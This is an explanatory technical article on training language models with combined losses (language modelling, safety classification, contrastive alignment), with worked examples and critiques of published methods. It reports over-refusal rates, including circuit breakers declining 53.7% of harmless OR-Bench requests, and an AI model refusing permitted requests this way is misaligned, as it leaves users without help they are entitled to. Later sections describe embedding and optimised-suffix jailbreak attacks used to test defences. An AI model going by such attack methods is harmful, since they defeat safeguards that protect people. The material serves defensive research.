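# Training language models on several losses at once: language modelling, safety classification and contrastive alignment

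## How a language model is trained on a loss

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Developers train it by adjusting the numbers inside it, a little at a time, to reduce a penalty called the loss. Usually the loss measures how badly the model predicts text. Some developers add further penalties, such as one for failing to recognise an unsafe request, and train the model on the total, called a combined loss. Each penalty in the total is a loss term, and its loss weight is the number it is multiplied by before being added. A combined loss is easy to write down, but choosing the loss weights is hard, for reasons that depend on how training works.

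### Tokens and the language-modelling loss

The pieces of text, called tokens, may be whole words or parts of words. The tutorial *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) gives the example of "jumps", which a model might handle as "jump" and "s". A model has a fixed vocabulary, often of tens of thousands of tokens, and at each position in a text it outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary. To generate text, software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text.

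In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) show a toy model with a vocabulary of four tokens. After "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the next token in the training text is "all", the loss at this position is the negative logarithm of 0.44, about 0.82. If it is "that", the loss is about 2.53. The loss is zero when the model gives the true token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The language-modelling loss, also called cross-entropy, is the average of these losses over all positions in a batch of text.

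Training on the language modelling loss requires no labelling because the text itself contains the right answer at every position, so developers can train on large amounts of text. *Large Language Models* (2025), a paper on uses of these models in physics, gives $10^{11}$ to $10^{14}$ tokens as the typical range. Safety classification does require labels, so a person or another model has to decide which requests are harmful.

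### One gradient step

The numbers that training adjusts are the model's parameters. (Engineers often call them "weights" too, which is unfortunate, since a loss weight is a different thing.) The gradient of a loss is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. A training step moves every parameter the other way:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

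Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters together and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

Jurafsky and Martin's chapter *Logistic Regression* has an example small enough to do by hand. A classifier labels reviews as positive or negative from two counts, the number of positive words and the number of negative words. It has three parameters, one for each count and one constant, which all start at zero. The first review contains three positive words and two negative ones, and its true label is "positive". The classifier initially gives that label a probability of 0.5, so the loss is 0.69. The gradient is (−1.5, −1.0, −0.5). With a learning rate of 0.1, one step moves the parameters to (0.15, 0.10, 0.05), which raises the probability of the true label to about 0.67 and lowers the loss to about 0.40.

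The step also raised the parameter for negative words, so they now count as mild evidence of a good review. This mistake can't be detected from one example, but later negative reviews would lower the parameter again. Because a single example can move a parameter the wrong way, developers usually average the gradient over a batch of examples before they take a step.

If the learning rate is too large, a training step can increase the loss. If the loss is $\theta^2$ and $\theta$ is 1, the gradient is 2. A learning rate of 0.1 moves $\theta$ to 0.8, and the loss falls from 1 to 0.64. A learning rate of 1.1 moves $\theta$ in the right direction but too far, to −1.2, and the loss rises to 1.44.

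A person sets the learning rate, either directly or by choosing a procedure that sets it, because the gradient does not determine it. A setting chosen this way is called a hyperparameter, unlike a parameter, which is learned during training. In the simplest combined losses, the loss weights are also hyperparameters.

### Hidden states and heads

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that turn each token into a list of numbers and pass the lists up through a stack of layers. Each layer revises the list for a token using the lists for the tokens before it, so the list for "it" in a sentence about a chicken and a road can pick up information about both. The list at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. Transformers usually have 12 to 96 or more layers, according to the 2025 draft of *Speech and Language Processing*. *Foundations of Large Language Models*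 (2025) lists the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 as having 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers.

A hidden state is not yet a prediction of anything. For that the model needs a head, a small output layer that reads hidden states for one purpose. The language-modelling head multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix and converts the result into one probability per token. A different head could read the same hidden states and output a single number, the probability that a request is unsafe. On a model of Llama 2's width, the simplest head of that kind needs 4,096 parameters and perhaps one more for a constant, which is almost nothing next to seven billion. (Transformers also contain "attention heads". Those sit inside the layers and have nothing to do with output.)

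Several heads can share one body of layers, a design that Crawshaw (2020), in *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks*, calls a shared trunk. When the safety head misclassifies a request, the gradient of its loss covers the head's few thousand parameters and, unless the developer blocks it, the shared layers below. A step against that gradient changes the hidden states that the language-modelling head also uses as input. Training the model to recognise unsafe requests therefore changes how it writes, for better or worse. Crawshaw uses the term negative transfer for cases where improvement on one task reduces performance on another.

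### Fine-tuning and small adapters

Jurafsky and Martin describe the three stages of training that a chat model normally goes through. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Instruction tuning uses the same loss on examples of instructions with good responses. Preference alignment then trains the model on pairs of responses, one that people accepted and one that they rejected, to make it favor the accepted kind. In their example, a user asks how to embezzle money, and the accepted response declines.

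Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on new data, which changes some or all of its parameters. A network that learns a new task can get worse at its old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Foundations of Large Language Models* gives a common remedy, which is to mix some of the old data into the new. A language-modelling term in a combined loss may help in a similar way, because the term increases if the model gets worse at predicting the training text.

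Changing all the parameters of a large model is expensive, so many developers change none of the original ones and train a small add-on, an adapter. The best-known method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Take a matrix $W$ inside the model with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million parameters. LoRA freezes $W$ and adds to it the product of two thin matrices: $A$, with 4,096 rows and, say, 8 columns, and $B$, with 8 rows and 4,096 columns. The layer then computes

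$$h = xW + xAB$$

and training adjusts only $A$ and $B$, which have 65,536 parameters between them, about 0.4% of the original count. After training, a developer can add $AB$ into $W$ once and for all, so the finished model runs no slower than before.

When adapters are trained on a combined loss, every loss term has to change the model through the same few adapter parameters, apart from what each head can do alone. Experiments are needed to tell whether this makes the terms compete more.

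### Data splits and seeds

Developers divide their data into three parts. They use the training set for gradient steps and the validation set, which Jurafsky and Martin call the development set, to compare models trained with different hyperparameters. They leave the test set untouched until the end, then report the model's score on it. They need this third set because the best validation score is partly luck. If they train 25 equally good models and score them on a small validation set, one will still come out on top, and its score will overstate how good it is. Correcting for this requires data that played no part in choosing the model.

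Training is also partly random. A neural network starts from small random parameters and is usually trained on its examples in random order. The random seed is the number that fixes these choices, so somebody can repeat the run. Changing only the seed produces a somewhat different model with somewhat different scores. This gives a rough standard for claims about loss weights. If two settings of the weights differ in score by less than two seeds with the same weights do, the experiment has not shown that either setting is better.

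### Why anyone adds losses together

A refusal is a response in which the model declines a request, and the refusal rate is the share of a stated set of requests that it declines. Over-refusal is declining harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. A model that declined everything would have a perfect refusal rate on harmful requests but would be useless, so that rate means little without a measure of over-refusal. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise decline.

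A developer building an assistant for a public service may want it to write well, decline harmful requests, and base its answers on the right documents. The language-modelling loss measures only the first of these. If a web page in the training text contains dangerous instructions, the loss falls when the model predicts them accurately, just as it does for a recipe. It also doesn't measure whether a fluent answer about a benefit came from the right regulation. The developer can therefore add a safety classification loss, which penalises wrong labels of "harmful" or "harmless", and a contrastive loss, which falls as the representations of a question and its matching document become more similar and those of mismatched pairs become less similar.

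General safety training leaves gaps of this kind. *GrandGuard* (2026) reports testing ten models on 500 unsafe prompts each about risks to older users. Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded safely to 89.8% of them, GPT-5.1 to 56.2%, and GPT-4.1 Mini to 22.6%. Newer models have since replaced these. The first-round judges came from two of the model families under test and agreed with each other 82% of the time, and the researchers settled the rest. But a spread from 23% to 90% is far too wide to blame on the judging. The test does not show that a safety term in the loss would close the gap.

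Another remedy is to leave the loss alone and change the data. If the fine-tuning text contains enough declined requests, the ordinary language-modelling loss will favour refusals, since refusals are then the text to predict. Instruction tuning already works this way. The main argument for a separate loss term is control. The yes-or-no judgement gets its own head and its own penalty, which a developer can raise or lower without collecting new examples.

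### The general form and where it came from

Training one network for several purposes is much older than chat models. Caruana (1993), in *Multitask Learning*, proposed it as a way to give a learning system useful inductive biases, which traditionally came from human experts writing their knowledge of a field into the system. Caruana argued that collecting additional training signals may often be more practical, and gave an example in which a network learned better when it trained on several related tasks at once. Related tasks need some of the same internal features, so training on one can improve performance on another.

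Later work kept the shared network and focused more on competition between tasks within it. Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, describe the standard approach as summing the task losses, each multiplied by a fixed or changing weight. They argue that this sum makes sense only when some setting of the parameters works well for all the tasks, which they consider rare.

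For a language model with the three aims above, the recipe gives

$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + \beta \, L_{\text{safe}} + \gamma \, L_{\text{align}}$$

where $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the language-modelling loss, $L_{\text{safe}}$ the safety classification loss and $L_{\text{align}}$ the contrastive loss. ("Align" here refers to matching representations with each other, and not to making a model behave as people want.) Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Memory-Augmented Knowledge Fusion with Safety-Aware Decoding for Domain-Adaptive Question Answering*, use this form for a system that answers questions about services for elderly people.

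Suppose the three terms are 2.0, 0.5 and 1.2 on some batch. With $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the combined loss is 2.0 + 0.5 + 0.12 = 2.62. Raising $\beta$ to 5 increases the combined loss to 4.62 without changing the model itself. It does change the next update, because the gradient of the combined loss is the sum of the terms' gradients, each multiplied by its loss weight, so the safety gradient now counts five times as much.

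Someone has to choose $\beta$ and $\gamma$, because the losses do not determine them. If one model predicts text better and another recognises unsafe requests better, then, as Sener and Koltun point out, nobody can rank the two without first saying how much each task matters, and that information is typically missing. Fu and colleagues report that they tuned both numbers by grid search on validation data. Grid search means training a model for each combination of values on a list and keeping the one that scores best, so someone still has to decide how to score the models.

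## The three terms and what each one asks for

The right sizes for $\beta$ and $\gamma$ depend on the sizes of the terms they multiply. The three terms start at different sizes and shrink at different rates as the model improves. One setting inside the contrastive loss can change that loss by a factor of more than ten thousand.

### The language-modelling loss

For a text of $T$ tokens, the language-modelling loss is

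$$L_{\text{LM}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability from a model with parameters $\theta$. The logarithm is natural, so the loss is in nats. If the model gives the true token a probability of 0.25, the loss at that position is 1.39 nats. A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.82 nats at every position, which is roughly the loss at the start of pretraining. The loss doesn't fall to zero on ordinary text, because most sentences could continue in more than one way. If a position has two equally common continuations, the lowest average loss any model can reach there is 0.69 nats.

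The gradient of this loss reaches the language-modelling head and every layer below it, down to the table that converts tokens into lists of numbers. It also runs back through the text because layers use information from earlier tokens, so a bad prediction at position 50 changes how the model processes positions 1 to 49. The gradient does not reach the safety head, because that head's output is not used to predict the next token.

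### A safety label from a head

Suppose a safety head outputs a score $s$ between 0 and 1, the probability that a prompt is harmful. The label $y$ is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one. The usual loss is binary cross-entropy:

$$L_{\text{safe}} = -\big[\,y\log s + (1-y)\log(1-s)\,\big]$$

A harmful prompt has a loss of 0.22 if its score is 0.8 and 1.61 if its score is 0.2. For a harmless prompt, these losses are reversed. A score of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 for both kinds of prompt, so an untrained head starts with a loss near 0.69, while an untrained language model starts near 10.82.

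The simplest head takes the dot product of the hidden state $h$ and a list of numbers $u$, then maps the result to a score $s$ between 0 and 1. The gradient with respect to the hidden state is then $(s-y)\,u$, where $y$ is the label. If the hidden state has only two numbers and $u = (2, -1)$, a harmful prompt ($y = 1$) scored 0.2 gives a gradient of (−1.6, 0.8), so a step against it raises the first number and lowers the second. At a score of 0.8, the gradient is a quarter of that size. This gradient changes the shared layers unless the developer blocks it at the head, in which case only the head learns.

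*ShieldHead* (Xuan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) trains only a small network attached to the last-layer hidden states of existing chat models, beside the language-modelling head. The network has about 1.1% as many trainable parameters as full fine-tuning would involve, and it produces a score after every token. On an 8-billion-parameter model, producing the score takes 0.4 milliseconds, while generating the token takes 48.

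Xuan and colleagues use the loss $L_{\text{prompt}} + L_{\text{res}} + \lambda L_{\text{token}}$. The first two terms are cross-entropies for the whole prompt and the whole response, each scored at its final token. The third covers every token, but no public dataset had labels for individual tokens. They therefore began by copying each sentence's label onto all its tokens, so even "the" was labelled harmful in a harmful sentence. To correct this, they kept a running average of the hidden states typical of each class, and during training moved each token's label towards the class whose average was closer to the token's hidden state.

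The table gives their results from removing parts of this loss, using a Llama 3.1 8B chat model. The scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if the classifier catches most harmful items and most of the items it flags are harmful.

| Training loss | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 78.1 | 81.7 |
| Without the prompt term | 74.1 | 81.1 |
| Without the response term | 78.1 | 79.1 |
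| Without the token term | 76.7 | 80.0 |
| Token term with uncorrected labels | 75.8 | 79.7 |

Each sentence-level term mostly helped with its own task. Adding the token term with crude labels gave slightly worse results than leaving it out. The smaller differences may not be reliable, because Xuan and colleagues report the response average for this same model as 81.7 in one place and 79.7 in another, a gap as large as several of the effects in the table.

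With Google's Gemma 2 9B as the chat model, the head scored 79.3 on prompts and 84.3 on responses. The best of the separate moderation models in the comparison, which have billions of parameters, scored 78.0 and 84.1. So the hidden states of an ordinary chat model contain about as much information on harm as a dedicated moderator extracts. The head still missed 32% to 37% of the harmful prompts in ToxicChat, a set of real user requests that are rarely harmful, compared with 3% to 4% in the tidier XSTest. The head's token-level F1 was 84.7 on 30 hand-labelled conversations, where flagging every token would have scored 78.6.

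A low safety loss is also easier to get than it looks. In the training data, 22% of the 37,976 prompt-response pairs have a harmful response. A head that output 0.22 for every text would have an average response loss of 0.53, which would be extraordinarily good as a language-modelling loss on ordinary text.

Because the gradient stops at the head, the chat model generates the same text as before. No other loss competes with language modelling, but the output becomes safer only if other software acts on the score, for instance by cutting off the response.

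### Refusals as training text

Training on harmful requests followed by refusals is a different kind of safety term, which uses $L_{\text{LM}}$ as its loss and needs no classification head or label. *Align in Depth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the typical method. If the model gives the first token of the refusal a probability of 0.05, the loss on that token is 3.00 nats. After training has raised the probability to 0.9, the loss is 0.11 nats. The gradient reaches the same parameters as the language-modelling gradient, including those of the language-modelling head. A developer controls the term's strength by changing the share of refusals in the data or by giving those examples their own loss weight.

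The language modelling loss trains the model to write a refusal. Binary cross-entropy trains a head to label the request as safe or unsafe, so a model could label unsafe requests almost perfectly and still answer them.

A weakness of training on refusals is that most of the loss, and so most of the learning, comes from the first few tokens. Even a model with no safety training can easily predict the rest of a reply that begins "I can't help". Zhang and colleagues found evidence consistent with this when they measured the token-by-token loss of several Llama models on harmful responses. The loss was highest at the first token and fell below 2 nats after the second. From the second token to the eighth, it was about the same for the safety-trained Llama 3 8B Instruct as for the pretrained version, so the safety-trained model had learned not to begin a harmful response but had learned much less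 about stopping one.

### The contrastive loss

The standard contrastive loss is InfoNCE. A model turns a query and several candidate texts into hidden states, and software compares them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists of numbers pointing the same way and −1 for opposite ones. Write $s_+$ for the similarity between the query and its match, and $s_1, \dots, s_K$ for its similarities to the $K$ non-matches:

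$$L_{\text{align}} = -\log\frac{e^{s_+/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{s_j/\tau}} = \log\Big(1+\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{-(s_+-s_j)/\tau}\Big)$$

The first form is the cross-entropy of a multiple-choice question, "which of these candidates is the match?". The second shows that only the gaps between the match and the non-matches count. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number, usually well below 1, that sets how much a given gap is worth. (It has nothing to do with the temperature that controls randomness when a chatbot generates text.)

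The table works out the loss for one match and seven non-matches.

| Similarities | $\tau = 0.5$ | $\tau = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| All eight equal | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| Match 0.8, all non-matches 0.2 | 1.13 | 0.00004 |
| Match 0.2, one non-match 0.8, the rest 0.2 | 2.33 | 12.00 |

In the middle row, the model and the data are the same in both columns, but the loss differs by a factor of about 26,000. No single loss weight can compensate for this, because lowering the temperature brings the loss on correct answers close to zero while making the loss on mistakes very large.

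The size of the contrastive term also depends on the number of candidates. With 1,023 non-matches at 0.2 instead of seven, the values in the middle row become 5.73 and 0.006. If a developer takes the non-matches from the batch, moving to a larger batch changes the size of the term even if $\gamma$ stays the same.

The gradient of the contrastive loss reaches every layer up to the one that supplies the hidden states. One model usually encodes both queries and documents, so the gradient changes how it represents both. The gradient doesn't reach the safety head, and it reaches the language-modelling head only in models that use the same matrix for that head and the input token embeddings.

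### What the temperature does to the gradient

Training depends on gradients, so the size of the loss is only part of the story. *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (2020) gives the gradient with respect to each similarity:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{align}}}{\partial s_j}=\frac{P_j}{\tau},\qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{align}}}{\partial s_+}=-\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{j=1}^{K}P_j$$

where $P_j$ is the probability that the loss formula assigns to non-match $j$. In the middle row of the table, the gradient on the match has a size of 1.36 at the higher temperature and 0.0009 at the lower. In the bottom row it is 1.81 and 20. The temperature also determines how the push divides among the non-matches. In the bottom row, the one that wrongly scored 0.8 receives 36% of it at a temperature of 0.5 and practically all of it at 0.05.

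According to Kim and Kim (2025), in *Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning*, the original InfoNCE loss of 2018 had no temperature, and later researchers added one. The six studies they list used values from 0.07 to 0.5. One group found that another's value of 0.1 did not suit its method and used 0.3 instead. Kim and Kim argue that no value works everywhere, because high and low temperatures each cause problems. At a temperature of 1, with a single non-match, even perfect similarities of 1 and −1 give the match a probability of only 0.88, so training keeps adjusting the model although the similarities cannot improve. At 0.1, the gradient vanishes too early. When the two similarities differ by 1.0, half the maximum, their formula gives a gradient of 0.48 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.0009 at 0.1.

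They count the early vanishing as a defect and replace the temperature with a fixed function. In a combined loss it could be an advantage, since pairs that are already well apart stop competing with the other terms. $\gamma$ also has little effect on those pairs, because ten times 0.00004 is still only 0.0004. A published value of $\gamma$ is therefore hard to interpret without the temperature and the number of candidates.

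### Two meanings of "alignment"

A lower contrastive loss is evidence of alignment only in the sense that related texts have similar representations, such as a question and the document that answers it, or a text and its paraphrase. In AI safety, alignment means that a model behaves as people intend. Inferring this from a lower contrastive loss requires a further argument, which depends on what the loss compares.

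If the hidden state of a question lies close to that of the right regulation, a search finds that regulation. Having the regulation in its context makes the model more likely to answer correctly, which is what the user and the developer want. The contrastive loss covers only the search, so the model can still misread the document, and the document can be out of date.

The argument for comparing harmful with harmless hidden states is bolder. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* that harmful requests and answers can take many formats, while the hidden states represent the same concept in all of them. The model computes its output from those hidden states, so if training moves the harmful ones away from where they used to be, the model should lose the harmful answer in every format. This works only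 if hidden states are shared across formats, including some that training never covered, and if moving them destroys the answer rather than leaving the model another way to produce it.

### Matching queries with documents

Shen and Macdonald (2026), in *GEM*, trained one model both to write and to search. It starts from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. Given a query, the model first writes out what the user seems to want and what would make a document relevant. Software then appends a special token, and the hidden state at that token represents the query together with the reasoning. The combined loss is

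$$L = 0.1\,L_{\text{LM}} + 1.0\,L_{\text{align}}$$

with a temperature of 0.02. The language-modelling term covers only the reasoning and leaves out the prompt. Its loss weight is small because the reasoning came from the same model before training, so the term only had to keep the model's writing as it was.

At that temperature, a non-match 0.6 below the match adds about $10^{-13}$ to the loss, and one 0.05 below adds 0.08. Almost all the training signal therefore comes from non-matches that score close to the match, so their quality matters. Shen and Macdonald had a language model write training documents, both matches that fit the reasoning and non-matches that are on the same topic but fail some requirement. Without these documents, the score on BRIGHT, a search benchmark whose queries need reasoning, fell from 29.1 to 25.8 out of 100.

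The researchers also trained a version without the language-modelling term. It could no longer write, and produced repetitive text or a mixture of languages. This is to be expected, because the contrastive term's gradients changed the layers under the language-modelling head and no other term constrained them. However, this version was slightly better at search, scoring 30.0 on BRIGHT when given reasoning from the full model. The language-modelling term therefore lowered the search score by about one point but preserved the model's ability to write.

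It preserved that ability well. GEM scored 82.1 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, up from the original Qwen model's 76.9, and 84.3 on an instruction-following test, down from 86.4. Some of its success at searching comes from its training data rather than from joint training. A version trained only with the contrastive loss scored 21.4 on BRIGHT with the older training data and 24.5 with GEM's, so the data account for about three of the eight points between 21.4 and 29.1.

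Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did much the same with images in *CAFe*. They fine-tuned LLaVA-OneVision, a model that answers questions about images, on 248,000 images with descriptions. The contrastive term matches each image with its description, and each description with its image, among the 1,024 pairs in a batch. They gave this term a loss weight of 10 and the language-modelling term a weight of 1, to bring the two to a similar size. Their language-modelling formula sums over tokens instead of averaging, which affects what those weights mean. Here the gradients could change every part of the model: the language model, the network that processes images, and the connector between them.

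Before fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model ranked the correct image first for only 18.2% of descriptions in the MSCOCO test. Fine-tuning raised this to 47.9%, compared with 37.8% for CLIP, a well-known model built for such matching. Yu and colleagues describe question-answering performance as comparable before and after fine-tuning. That is fair for MMMU, a set of college-level questions, where the score went from 47.3 to 47.0, but generous for MMStar, where it fell from 60.9 to 56.8, or about 60 more wrong answers out of 1,500. Training with the contrastive term alone lowered the scores further, to 44.4 on MMMU and 53.9 on MMStar, so the language-modelling term partly protected the model's question-answering ability.

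### Separating harmful from harmless hidden states

Simko and colleagues built their loss from triplets. Each compares an anchor with something it should be near and something it should be far from. They kept a frozen copy of the original model for reference. Write $h$ for a hidden state in the frozen copy, $h'$ for the same one in the model under training, and $\bar h'$ for the average of the new harmful hidden states in the batch. The loss terms for a harmless and a harmful example are

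$$L_{\text{harmless}}=\max\big(0,\; d(h,h')-d(h',\bar h')+m_1\big)$$

$$L_{\text{harmful}}=\max\big(0,\; d(h',\bar h')-d(h',h)+m_2\big)$$

where $d$ is a distance, a mix of straight-line and cosine distance. Lowering the harmless term keeps a hidden state near its old position and away from the harmful cluster. Lowering the harmful term gathers harmful hidden states together, far from where they used to be. The margins $m_1$ and $m_2$, set to 500 and 1,500, determine how far is far enough.

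Suppose a harmful hidden state lies 900 from its old position and 200 from the cluster's average. The term is 200 − 900 + 1,500 = 800. If training moves the state 1,800 away from its old position, the expression becomes negative, so the loss and its gradient are zero. InfoNCE at a low temperature behaves similarly, but less abruptly.

The combined loss weights the harmless term at 0.5, the harmful term at 0.4 and a third term at 0.9. The third term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's next-token probabilities on harmless text have moved from the original model's. It serves the same purpose as a language-modelling loss elsewhere. These weights can't be compared with those in GEM because the losses differ in scale. A harmful term of 800 would contribute 320 after weighting, while the language-modelling loss on typical text is a few nats.

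Training updated only LoRA adapters, and the hidden states came from layers 20 to 31. A distance measured at layer 20 gives no gradient to adapters above that layer, whereas the divergence term depends on the final probabilities, so its gradient can reach adapters at any depth. A second version added harder examples by training a small module, inserted at a random layer between 0 and 20, to push the model into harmful responses. Runs with this module switched on supplied 30% of the harmful hidden states used in training.

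The most severe test was an embedding attack, where an attacker with a copy of the model changes the numbers that enter its first layer instead of typing a prompt. The researchers attacked Llama 3 8B Instruct six times on each of 41 harmful behaviours and kept the most harmful result for each. The table includes two earlier defences, circuit breakers and RepBend, that also train on hidden states. The last two columns give the number of behaviours for which the attack succeeded, according to two automatic judges.

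| Model | StrongREJECT | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 37 | 41 |
| Circuit breakers | 12 | 37 |
| RepBend | 16 | 30 |
| Triplet, no use of the harmful cluster | 9 | 38 |
| Triplet, harmful cluster only | 3 | 32 |
| Full triplet loss | 5 | 27 |
| Full triplet loss with harder examples | 2 | 31 |

The fall from 29% to 5% that Simko and colleagues report in their introduction is the step from 12 to 2, measured from circuit breakers rather than the undefended model. The choice of judge matters more than the choice of defence. Simko and colleagues think the HarmBench judge counts a compliant opening as a success even when the rest of the answer is gibberish, and they give an example. If they are right, most of the remaining "successes" are useless to an attacker, but the defence has broken the answer without producing a refusal.

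In the middle rows, the part of the loss that gathers harmful hidden states into a cluster lowered the StrongREJECT count from 9 to 3. Adding the part that keeps harmless hidden states away from that cluster raised it to 5, though a difference of two behaviours in 41 means little. Simko and colleagues still call this second part important, mainly because it gained 0.02 on a different measurement, described below, but that is weak support. Attacks that add an optimised string of tokens to the prompt never succeeded against the model trained with the full loss, according to either judge. One such attack had succeeded on 52.5% of behaviours against the original model, by the HarmBench judge's count.

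The different measurement directly tests the premise about formats. The researchers rewrote 159 harmful behaviours with random capitals and in five other languages. For each rewritten version, they divided the distance the defence had moved its hidden states by the distance it had moved the original's, then took the lowest ratio for each behaviour. A ratio of 1 means the change carried over completely. The average was 0.80 by straight-line distance and 0.66 by cosine distance, against 0.63 and 0.49 for circuit breakers. So the premise largely holds for fairly simple changes like these.

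The full loss reduced general ability only slightly. Its GSM8K score went from 75.4 to 74.3, while RepBend's dropped to 49.1. But the result did not transfer well to a second model. On Mistral 7B, with the same settings, the attack still succeeded on 14 of 41 behaviours with the triplet loss, against 17 with circuit breakers, according to the StrongREJECT judge. The triplet loss did worse according to the HarmBench judge, with the attack succeeding on 40 behaviours, against 35 with circuit breakers.

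None of those benchmarks tests for over-refusal, an obvious danger when training pushes everything that looks harmful into one cluster. Zhang and colleagues did test their method, DeepAlign, for over-refusal. It uses a different loss on hidden states. DeepAlign rewrites each harmful request into a harmless one and answers that. Training then moves the hidden states of the harmful conversation in the direction from the harmful version to the harmless one, while a second term keeps the hidden states of harmless conversations where they were. The researchers computed the loss after layer 32, the last, but trained only layers 21 to 30. The gradient passes through layers 31 and 32 without changing them, because the researchers feared that layers so close to the loss would overfit.

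The original Llama 3 8B Instruct refused 11.9% of OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful. It refused 10.1% with DeepAlign and 53.7% with circuit breakers. The scoring counts any reply that isn't a direct answer as a refusal, so some of that 53.7% may be garbled text, which also leaves the user's question unanswered.

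## A published combined loss taken apart

Fu and colleagues built KARMA to answer elderly people's questions about matters such as health subsidies and transit cards, and they trained it on the three loss terms described above. They give a formula for nearly every part of the system, so a reader can work out which parameters each loss term would change. They say much less about the loss weights.

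### The parts of the system

KARMA adds three parts to LLaMA-7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023. The retrieval part uses two small encoders to turn the question and each document into lists of numbers. It then weights each document by its similarity to the question, using the same exponential formula as InfoNCE with a temperature of 0.05. If two documents have similarities of 0.8 and 0.6, the first gets about 55 times the weight of the second. The weighted average of the documents' lists is called the fused knowledge.

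A gate controls how much of this knowledge enters the language model. At a gate value of 0, the model's representation of a token stays unchanged. At 0.1, the result is nine tenths the original representation and one tenth a mixture computed from that representation and the fused knowledge. Fu and colleagues feed the result into the model's cross-attention layers, which take input from a second source as well as the text so far. LLaMA has no such layers, so they must have added some, but they don't describe them.

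The safety-aware decoder has two detectors. One scores the whole request before the model starts to answer, using the average of the prompt's final hidden states. The other scores each token as the model generates it. When either score passes its threshold, the decoder multiplies a learned mask vector by a setting called $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ and subtracts the result from the next-token logits. Subtracting 3 from a token's logit divides its odds by about 20.

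### Three terms or four

Fu and colleagues first give the combined loss with the three familiar terms. In their next section it has a fourth:

$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + \beta L_{\text{safe}} + \gamma L_{\text{align}} + \delta L_{\text{gate}}, \qquad L_{\text{gate}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert z_t \rVert_1$$

Here $z_t$ is the list of gate values at token $t$, and the double bars mean the sum of their absolute values. Reducing the value of this penalty closes the gate, so the model relies less on the documents. The two versions agree only if $\delta$ is zero.

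They tuned $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ by grid search, but neither the text nor the results table gives the values they tried, the values they chose or the score they used to choose. They don't mention how they set $\delta$. They report a batch size of 32 and a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$. They omit the temperature of the contrastive loss and the number of documents it compares, so $\gamma$ would be hard to interpret even if they had published it.

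The most important omission is the selection score. If one setting gets 86% of answers right and declines 12% of unsafe requests, while another gets 84% right and declines 60%, choosing by accuracy alone would mean picking the less safe system.

One of the three numbers they tuned, $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$, changes how the trained model generates text. It is not a loss weight, so a developer can raise or lower it without training the model again.

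### What each formula would train

Fu and colleagues describe the gate and the decoder as lightweight adapters, which suggests that they froze LLaMA's own parameters. If they did, and if the encoders were trainable, the gradients would reach these parts:

| Loss term | Parameters its gradient can reach |
|---|---|
| Language modelling | The gate, and the encoders through the fused knowledge |
| Safety classification | The request-level safety head, and the gate and encoders through the hidden states |
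| Contrastive | The encoders only |
| Gate penalty | The gate, and the encoders through the fused knowledge |

The contrastive term can therefore interfere with the others only inside the encoders. If Fu and colleagues froze the encoders, this term is constant for any given batch, so its gradient is zero and $\gamma$ has no effect on training.

The other terms all affect the gate. The language-modelling loss opens it when the documents help to predict the answer, and the penalty closes it. The safety loss moves it in whichever direction makes unsafe requests easier to recognise.

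No term in the combined loss trains the token-by-token detector. The safety loss uses only the request-level score. The language-modelling loss can't train the detector either, even if Fu and colleagues computed it after the decoder's adjustment, because the adjustment depends only on whether the detector's score is above the threshold. A tiny change in the score almost never moves it across the threshold, so the gradient is zero. They may have trained this detector separately or reused the parameters of the request-level head, but they mention neither.

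The mask has a similar problem. The language-modelling loss can train it only if the adjustment is switched on during training, and the mask would then learn whatever helps predict the training text. Fu and colleagues also describe training the model to write a refusal marker when the request-level score passes a threshold. That would require another loss term or training examples that contain the marker, and they give neither.

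The safety loss is the usual binary cross-entropy, with the probability of rejection as the score. Its label, $y_{\text{safe}}$, has a confusing name, because a label of 1 pushes the model towards refusing. If 1 means "safe", as the name suggests, the loss trains the model to refuse harmless requests and answer harmful ones. Fu and colleagues write that this loss "enforces refusal when needed", so 1 probably marks a request that the model should refuse.

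### What a token detector needs

Training a detector to classify individual tokens requires a label and a loss for every token. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a method for labelling the tokens in an unsafe response. Several language models continue the text from each token. The unsafe label begins at the first token where at least 85% of the continuations are unsafe or controversial and a separate model judges the text so far to be already unsafe. All later tokens get the same label. The loss is the average cross-entropy over all the tokens in the response.

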